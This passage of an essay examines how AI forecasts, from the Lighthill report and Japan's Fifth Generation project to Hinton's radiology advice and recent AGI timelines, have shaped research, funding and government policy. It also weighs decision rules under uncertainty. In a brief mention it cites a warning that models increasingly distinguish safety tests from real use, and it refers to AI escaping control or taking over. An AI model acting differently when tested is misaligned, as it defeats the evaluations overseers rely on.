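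The committee was right that the translations of the time were poor, but it had considered only the needs of American agencies reading Russian. Researchers in Europe and Japan continued to work on machine translation, and by 1990 the European Commission was using a system called Systran. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, judged that it conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, though people still had to edit the results. The committee had printed poor output from four systems, one of which was probably a forerunner of Systran.

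### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had never worked in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent 39 working days on the job, for which he charged £12.60 a day, according to Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*

Lighthill (1972) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Some respected scientists were still telling him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He blamed the disappointments largely on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows far faster than the size of the problem. With ten choices at each step, a ten-step problem has 10 billion possible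 paths. Programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, so he saw little hope for general-purpose ones. He had a higher opinion of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but doubted that AI made sense as a single field.

Funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). It is disputed whether Lighthill caused this or gave officials a reason to do what they already wanted. Agar found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Bushell adds that the two main AI centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers, and that the council seems to have worried about the cost. Edinburgh was also divided. Of its leading researchers, Richard Gregory had left in 1970 and Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

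Funders in the United States were also cutting back, which makes it less likely that one British report explains the decline. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, quotes Hans Moravec recalling that researchers felt they couldn't promise the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, less than in their last proposal, "so they promised more". ARPA eventually cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Garvey also credits Simon and Newell's confident predictions of 1957 with attracting ARPA's money. That is harder to establish, because the US government founded ARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and the agency might have funded computing research anyway.

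Lam, a former civil servant, offers a plausible explanation of how one opinion could have mattered so much. He had served on a research board and a jury at about the same time, and noticed that the members of both stayed silent until somebody expressed a strong view, which the rest then supported. He thinks Lighthill's report had a similar effect on the scientific establishment, and that it most influenced people who hadn't read it.

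Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that "the development of AI has been very much as I forecast". Lam also judged that Lighthill had been right more often than wrong, but expected critics to object that the report was partly self-fulfilling. The fairest tests of Lighthill's forecasts are tasks that well-funded researchers elsewhere kept working on. He had been pessimistic about speech recognition, and in 1990 Lam knew of no product that could recognise continuous speech, despite work by large companies in several countries. The slow progress of British research into general-purpose AI is much weaker evidence that Lighthill was right, because his report had probably helped to stop that research.

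### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, which would use AI to work out what a user wanted and then do it. The government budgeted about $500 million. Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems, praised the project at its launch in Tokyo. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

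In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in response. Within months, thirteen American companies had formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon had started its Strategic Computing Initiative, worth $1 billion over ten years. Europe followed with the ESPRIT programme, worth $1.5 billion over five years, and Britain with the Alvey programme, worth $500 million. Together, the three government programmes planned to spend six times as much as the Japanese project that had prompted them.

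Garvey calls the threat empty because the project was basic research with no plans for commercial products. Its results were modest. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992 that Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and offered to give the software away. The technical approach had looked sensible in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in another direction. The project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

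It is harder to say how much of the Western spending was due to Feigenbaum. Japanese cars and electronics had already alarmed American politicians and executives, and the New York Times said the Pentagon had acted only "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge. But Lam attributes AI's recovery in Britain in the early 1980s mainly to the Fifth Generation project. Feigenbaum's warning seems to have succeeded because it gave funders who already feared Japan a reason to pay for AI.

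By the late 1980s the boom was faltering. Garvey quotes an attendee at a conference on the Strategic Computing Initiative who called it "already a success" because "We've got the money."

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, according to Inside Story, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

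Demand for radiologists grew instead. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average American radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

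Hinton's advice depended not only on his forecast about AI's accuracy but also on reading images being most of a radiologist's job, hospitals trusting the software and demand for scans not rising. If AI lets each radiologist handle 1.5 times as many scans but doctors order 1.6 times as many, hospitals need about 7% more radiologists. Gans, an economist who heard the talk, argues that the accuracy forecast was also too optimistic. He says AI has done well at detecting things in clean data, but many conditions don't have enough well-classified images to train it, and somebody still has to know what to ask.

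Hinton later told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he still thinks he was right about the direction, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, which suggests that the people who run them did not take his advice. If medical schools and hospitals had followed it and taken no new trainees for five years, the country could have had up to about 6,000 fewer radiologists, and it takes around nine years to train a replacement from the start of medical school.

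Predictions about AI may have changed some medical students' career plans. *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports a survey of 281 medical students, of whom 9.6% said AI's impact would change their choice of specialty, 33.8% said perhaps and 56.6% said it wouldn't. Students who were willing to choose radiology were more hesitant than the others, and their answers matter most. They may be a small group, as only 34 of the 476 medical students in Saudi Arabia whom Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020) surveyed in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* named it as their first choice.

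These surveys measure what students said they would do, not what they later did, and they can't separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else students had heard about AI. If fear of AI did keep some people out of radiology, it may have added to the shortage that now makes his advice look so bad, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### What researchers choose to work on

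A forecast can change what researchers study, or at least what they call it. Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in his response to Lighthill's report, for the use of computers to understand the mind. He resigned from Edinburgh in 1974 and moved to Sussex. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend his department probably hastened the move, although he had been in conflict with colleagues before the report.

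Researchers who expect AGI soon have less reason to start slow projects. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a project is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within *M* years, a project that takes *T* years has a 0.5^(*T*/*M*) chance of finishing in time. The table compares two AGI dates, with years counted from 2026.

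| Even-odds date | Two-year project finishes first | Six-year project finishes first | How many times as valuable the six-year project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 82% | 55% | 1.5 |
| 2042 | 92% | 77% | 1.2 |

The first date is the median from the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, and the second is AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI. Someone who believes the earlier date should be more reluctant to start a doctorate or build a new research institute. But the calculation exaggerates the effect if the work would still be useful after AGI arrives. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will soon do some projects much faster, which would be a reason to postpone them.

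The February 2026 survey offers some evidence that timelines affect priorities. The leaders rated whether their community should devote more or fewer resources to various risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). "Misaligned AI takeover", in which AI systems with the wrong goals seize power, averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards devoting fewer.

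Expecting AGI early may not cause that difference. Respondents with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, although the correlation was weak (−0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in these estimates). People who think takeover is likely have good reason to spend more on preventing it, regardless of when they expect AGI.

The leaders most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent dictatorship. Its average score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more resources for it. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy and policy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. That fits the idea that short timelines favour work that could produce results soon, but there are other explanations. The question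 was about additional resources, so a leader could consider technical research the most important field but think it already had enough. A critic also pointed out that the organisers had recommended essays about AI-enabled takeovers to attendees. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

There is even less evidence about how forecasts affect people's choice of employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because of the danger, while Neel Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind for the same reason and said he would leave if he thought his work didn't reduce the risks. These are anecdotes, and they don't show whether alarming forecasts make people more or less likely to work at AI companies on average. To find out, somebody would need to follow a large group of researchers, record their forecasts, and see who changed jobs.

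### Grants and investment

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has explained how its forecasts affected its grants. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and gave this as part of the case for making AI risk a priority. Even a small chance of something so important could justify the money, so he didn't need to believe it was likely. A 10% forecast is also hard to refute, because it will still look reasonable if nothing has happened by 2036.

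Four years later, the organisation published Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AGI would arrive, which she based on estimates of computing power. Her report therefore can't have prompted the original decision to fund work on AI risk, though it may have influenced the size or type of later grants. The organisation paid for the report, which shows that it thought the date mattered to its spending.

In September 2022 another funder, the Future Fund, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its probabilities for AGI and for a resulting catastrophe. It explained that if its views were mistaken, it might be spending far too much or far too little on AI. The fund closed that November, before it could act on the results, because its money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the following year.

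Prizes like these reward arguments that persuade the funder, which may not be the most accurate ones. They are still better than the situation Moravec described, in which researchers competed for money by making bigger promises, because someone could win a prize by arguing that the funder should give the field less.

The link between forecasts and commercial investment is harder to document. Investment in AI companies doesn't prove that investors expect AGI by any given date. An investor could back Anthropic because its revenue is growing fast, yet think talk of superintelligence is nonsense.

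Sarma and colleagues treat investment as useful evidence about the future because investors lose money if they are wrong. They also say that forecasting models based on computing power increasingly shape investment. If so, investment is partly a reaction to the forecasts, and people who cite it as independent support for short AI timelines are counting the same evidence twice.

### Warnings to governments and the public

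In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no policy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about these to sign but left governments to decide what treating the risk as a priority meant.

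Within six months, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and announced an institute to test advanced models, and President Joe Biden had ordered American developers to share the results of certain safety tests. The warnings probably contributed, but so did the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Biden's order covered many subjects besides catastrophe. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some effects lasted. Sarma and colleagues list Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that now evaluate what AI can do.

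The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was more specific. In it, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their request is harder to dismiss as ignorance because they build the technology, but they did not specify what the government should require.

Trump still rejected new rules in September. Yet his government had restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June, a month before the letter. Officials can evidently reject the case for slowing AI down but restrict particular models when they see a more immediate reason.

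Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments make so little use of forecasts partly because a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that chance. A forecast that the risk is 20% without mandatory testing and 12% with it would be more useful, but it requires a second judgement that is no easier to check than the first.

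### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the event it forecasts. A forecast that AGI is close can bring it closer by persuading investors to spend more and rival companies and countries to hurry. In 2018, after China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Garvey saw a new arms race developing. He thought the Chinese threat might have more substance than the Japanese one.

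How much a forecast speeds up AGI depends on how fast progress already is. Suppose AGI requires a certain amount of effective compute, and an early forecast persuades investors to triple their spending on computing power. If effective compute was already growing tenfold a year, the extra money brings AGI forward by about six months. If it was only doubling every year, the same money brings AGI forward by about 19 months. The extra money may achieve nothing if AGI requires a new idea. Governments committed billions of dollars to the programmes that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project, but those programmes didn't produce the machines Feigenbaum had described.

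A warning can have the opposite effect, by persuading people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it acts, and the probability that the government acts is five times the risk a trusted forecaster announces.

| Announced risk | Chance that the government acts | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 10.5% | 53% | 10.5% |
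| 20% | 100% | 2% |

A forecast of AI risk can change the risk if the government reacts to it. Suppose a forecast of 2% reassures the government and the risk rises to 18%, while a forecast of 20% prompts it to act and the risk falls to 2%. If the risk falls in a straight line between those two cases as the forecast rises, only a forecast of about 10.5% remains accurate after the government has reacted. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster could in principle publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters have responded to it. But the pollster has to know how voters will respond, and nobody knows how people will respond to forecasts about AI.

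Some forecasters already allow for how people respond to these predictions. In the 2023 debate, a few of the worried participants lowered their estimates because public attention to AI risk was growing.

These forecasts are harder to score because they can change what governments do. Suppose the true risk is either 20%, as a forecaster warned, or only 0.1%. If the government ignores the warning and nothing happens, the odds that the warning was correct fall by about 20%. If the government acts, and action would have cut a real 20% risk to 2%, survival lowers those odds by only about 2%. People who gave a good warning will then have almost the same record as people who raised a false alarm.

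Some forecasters avoid part of the problem by making their predictions conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments do slow it down, those forecasts will be neither right nor wrong. But companies have already paused some of their work, so the forecasters need to say in advance how long or how widespread a slowdown must be to count. Otherwise they can blame a missed date on any pause.

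Looking at places that ignored a prediction can help us judge whether it was right. Europe and Japan continued with machine translation after 1966, so we can partly judge ALPAC's pessimism by what researchers achieved there. No such comparison is possible for human extinction, since a catastrophe in one country would reach all the others. The best substitute is a record of what a dangerous system did before anyone corrected or withheld it, such as the results of OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it then shelved. The public never used the model, so we don't know what harm it would have caused, but the test results are still evidence about whether the warnings had a basis.

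## How should one act on a forecast that may be wrong?

Someone who doubts a forecast still has to decide what to do, and waiting is also a decision. Choosing well often doesn't require an exact probability, because the same choice can be best across a wide range of probabilities. It therefore helps to find the probability at which the best choice changes, and then judge whether the evidence supports a figure above or below it.

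### The break-even belief

A hypothetical funder can pay for one of two AI safety projects. The slow one trains a new generation of researchers. It is worth 10 units if AGI takes more than twelve years to arrive, and nothing otherwise. The quick one develops safety tests and is worth 6 units if AGI takes more than three years. The funder has two forecasts and doesn't know which to believe.

| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
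|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI takes more than 12 years | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that AGI takes more than 3 years | 60% | 95% |
| Expected value of the slow project | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Expected value of the quick project | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Call the funder's degree of belief in the early forecast *q*. Then

slow project = 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*

quick project = 3.6*q* + 5.7(1 − *q*) = 5.7 − 2.1*q*

The quick project is better when 5.7 − 2.1*q* > 8 − 6*q*, that is, when *q* is above 2.3/3.9, or about 59%. A funder who gives the early forecast 20% and one who gives it 50% should both choose the slow project, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to make this choice.

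The funder can use the same figures to estimate how much a better forecast is worth. At 50%, the slow project has an expected value of 5. If the funder could first find out which forecast was right, the expected value would rise to 5.8 (the average of 3.6 and 8), so finding out is worth up to 0.8 units. At 10%, it is worth only 0.16, because the funder would probably still choose the slow project.

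The break-even point also depends on guesses about how much the projects are worth. If the slow project is worth 12 instead of 10, the funder needs to be 76% confident in the early forecast before switching. If it is worth 8, the funder needs to be only 26% confident. After months of arguing about timelines, a funder might learn more by reassessing the projects.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Against this, he says safety work may achieve more now, while few people do it. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

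### Why a mix can beat either project

Splitting the budget between the two projects can achieve more than giving it all to the better one, because the first dollars spent on a project often do the most good. Suppose half the budget achieves 71% of what the whole budget would, as it does if value grows with the square root of spending. An even split is then worth 4.0 under the early forecast and 9.7 under the late one, which in each case is more than either project would achieve with the whole budget. If every dollar did equal good, a split would achieve only an average of the two projects' values, so it could never beat the better project.

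The best split still changes with the funder's beliefs, but gradually. A funder certain of the early forecast should put about 24% of the money into the slow project, and one certain of the late forecast about 66%. Even with weaker diminishing returns, a funder who gives each forecast a 50% chance should prefer an even split as long as half the budget achieves more than 52% of each project's value. Some projects don't meet this condition. A half-funded research institute, for example, may achieve almost nothing. In that case, one funder can back the slow project and another the quick one.

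According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ord, Ord thinks people can divide the work by specialising in different time horizons, but should not act as though their own horizon were certain. In his Forethought essay, Ord advises governments to give more weight to early AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early dates.

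He also shows the risk of planning around a single date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On those odds, a plan that assumed the most likely term had a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which would have disrupted such a plan within a year.

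### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is a good way to decide which plans to write, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend, because a government choosing between two scenarios still needs at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

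The RAND review sorts measures by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it comes early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense mainly if it comes late.

Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for a commercial release. Support for research should continue regardless of timelines. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the programmes beforehand. If a retraining system takes three years to set up and most job losses come within two years of the first, a government that starts only after the first losses will have the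 system ready at least a year after most of them.

They suggest concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither is ready to use. The first is too long to test, since even two working weeks is 80 hours, five times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably. The second needs a definition of "substantially". By Anthropic's own index, the company has already passed the threshold if doing large parts of a task counts, but is still far from it if AI has to lead. Triggers based on safety tests have another weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

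Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy much. They would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment. This leaves room for judgement, but it also lets officials keep reassessing and never act. A government could reduce that risk by naming in advance who must respond to a trigger and by when, while leaving the response itself open.

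Their advice mostly holds even where the review's facts are wrong, but readers should check those facts at their sources, especially since language models drafted most of the text. The review repeats the 2012 claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which Grace had traced in 2016 to a misread column. One chapter says that a Google model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but the next lists ARC-AGI-2 among the tests on which leading models remain well below expert level.

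Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the institutions they recommend would not mature in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. That is a reason for governments to start with the measures they can finish quickly.

### Measures that hold across forecasts

People with very different forecasts can support the same measures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, sets out where Kokotajlo, Lifland and another coauthor of *AI 2027* agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. The three *AI 2027* coauthors had median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. All five nevertheless wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check the systems, and governments to build enough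 expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

When they wrote the essay in late 2025, all five co-authors thought such powerful AI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Auditing and disclosure look at least as useful after that revision as before it, so their value does not seem to depend on the earlier forecast.

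A measure that everyone supports may not be enough for people who think the danger is great. Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect the methods that control today's systems to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Many measures that help even if the risk is negligible are cheap, and some of them would do little in a real emergency.

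In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later, through reporting rules, whistleblower protections, testing capacity and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They argue that this would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. That seems optimistic for mandatory testing and reporting, which small developers have fewer staff to handle. A government can also misuse the capacity it builds or never use it.

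Kapoor and Narayanan put more emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. These steps would help against human attackers whether or not they use AI. They also think that restricting the most capable models helps for only a few months, until openly available models catch up, though they accept that defenders could use that time.

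Kapoor and Narayanan's essay mainly concerns people who misuse AI. Better computer security would also hinder an AI system trying to escape human control, but nobody knows how well it would work against a system much more capable than the defenders. Resilience also requires many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government does badly, so it may be less likely to happen than a more restrictive policy.

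### What a government may impose

A private funder can act on a hunch because it is spending its own money. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object when a state uses those forecasts to limit people's freedom. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not impose such limits on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for example, it has to explain to the people who would have benefited why they should make the sacrifice. A forecast of 10% risk is a poor explanation if the forecasters can't justify the number.

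In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure is harder to justify if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, falls on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process through an emergency order. They don't rule out precaution, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want.

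This argument convincingly shows that policies need public reasons, but not that inaction is neutral. If AI development endangers everyone, most people haven't agreed to that danger and could reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible. A government can also often justify a rule without estimating the risk of extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is reason enough to require better containment during tests, but not to stop AI development for ten years. The legitimacy argument is therefore strongest against measures that only a high estimate of existential risk could justify.

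### False alarms and missed alarms

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Defenders of the precautionary principle would act before there is proof, because some harms can't be undone. Ord makes a related point, that a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts also consider that outcome credible. He thinks uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events themselves, when only the crudest responses will be left.

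Winter and Bullock reply that strict early rules may drive development to countries with less oversight and delay AI's benefits. They add that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate when the nature of the risk is uncertain.

Defenders of precaution can reply that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can repeal a bad rule. The history that Kapoor and Narayanan recount only partly supports the claim about repeal. The US government dropped its restrictions on exporting encryption software after court rulings and executive action. But the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after a wave of dynamite attacks helped build a lasting apparatus. A rule can also do permanent harm by delaying a treatment, because some patients die before it exists. Extinction is still far worse than any of these harms, so irreversibility favours precaution most when a measure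 is temporary and the possible catastrophe is very large.

A break-even calculation can compare the two kinds of error. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when

probability of the danger > cost of acting / (loss if it happens × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and each of three invented measures would halve its probability.

| Measure | Cost, including lost benefits | Break-even probability |
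|---|---|---|
| Government testing agency | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Licences for the largest models | $5 billion | 1% |
| Halt of several years | $200 billion | 40% |

One adviser puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 3%, roughly as far apart as superforecasters and AI experts were on extinction in the 2022 tournament. Both should support the testing agency and oppose the halt. They disagree only about the licences, so a better forecast would help only with that decision. If the catastrophe were larger, a lower probability would be enough to justify each of the three policies.

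A false alarm does harm beyond the money a government spends. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, rules that prevent people from using AI for defence, and research that nobody attempts. They think governments can easily underrate these losses because the harm from a missed alarm is vivid and people can see who failed to prepare. But governments can also underrate the benefits of preparation, because nobody sees a catastrophe that it prevented.

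False alarms also reduce trust. If a forecaster gives five accurate warnings of separate 10% risks, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five disasters happens. Many listeners will have stopped paying attention by then. Naming a year makes this worse. Ord says most people take a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expects some of this in 2027 because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing their full range of dates, including the chance that all of them are wrong.

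Failing to prepare for a real risk may also lead to worse rules than acting early would. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments neglect resilience now, they may later have to impose restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. People who fear overregulation therefore also have a reason to prepare.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If extinction is bad enough, even a minuscule chance of it might seem to justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They think this reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community.

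A tiny chance of extinction outweighs every other concern only if we count a vast number of future people. About 8 billion people are alive today, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would save eight of them on average. That would justify a cheap safety measure but not a halt to AI development. If 10 million billion people could live in the future, the same one-in-a-billion chance amounts to 10 million lives. How much those possible lives should count is a moral question that we can't answer by forecasting.

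Even someone who gives tiny risks their full weight may not know whether to act on them, because a measure meant to reduce them could also backfire. A halt to AI development might hand the lead to a less careful developer, or delay a technology that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If the halt has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-billion chance of causing it, giving both risks their full weight means rejecting the halt. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. A government can therefore reasonably ignore risks so small that nobody can show whether a measure would raise or lower them.

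The estimates in the AI debate are much larger than the tiny probabilities associated with Pascal's wager. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications. They object that nobody has good grounds for such numbers, which is a better objection than comparing them to Pascal's wager.

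Winter and Bullock come close to the wager when they say that, if governments take transformative AI seriously, virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds will be worth its cost. They start from a real possibility rather than a minuscule one, but there still has to be evidence that a measure improves the odds at all. Measures also compete for money and staff. If one billion-dollar programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points and another by 0.01, a government that can afford only one should fund the first, however bad the catastrophe would be.
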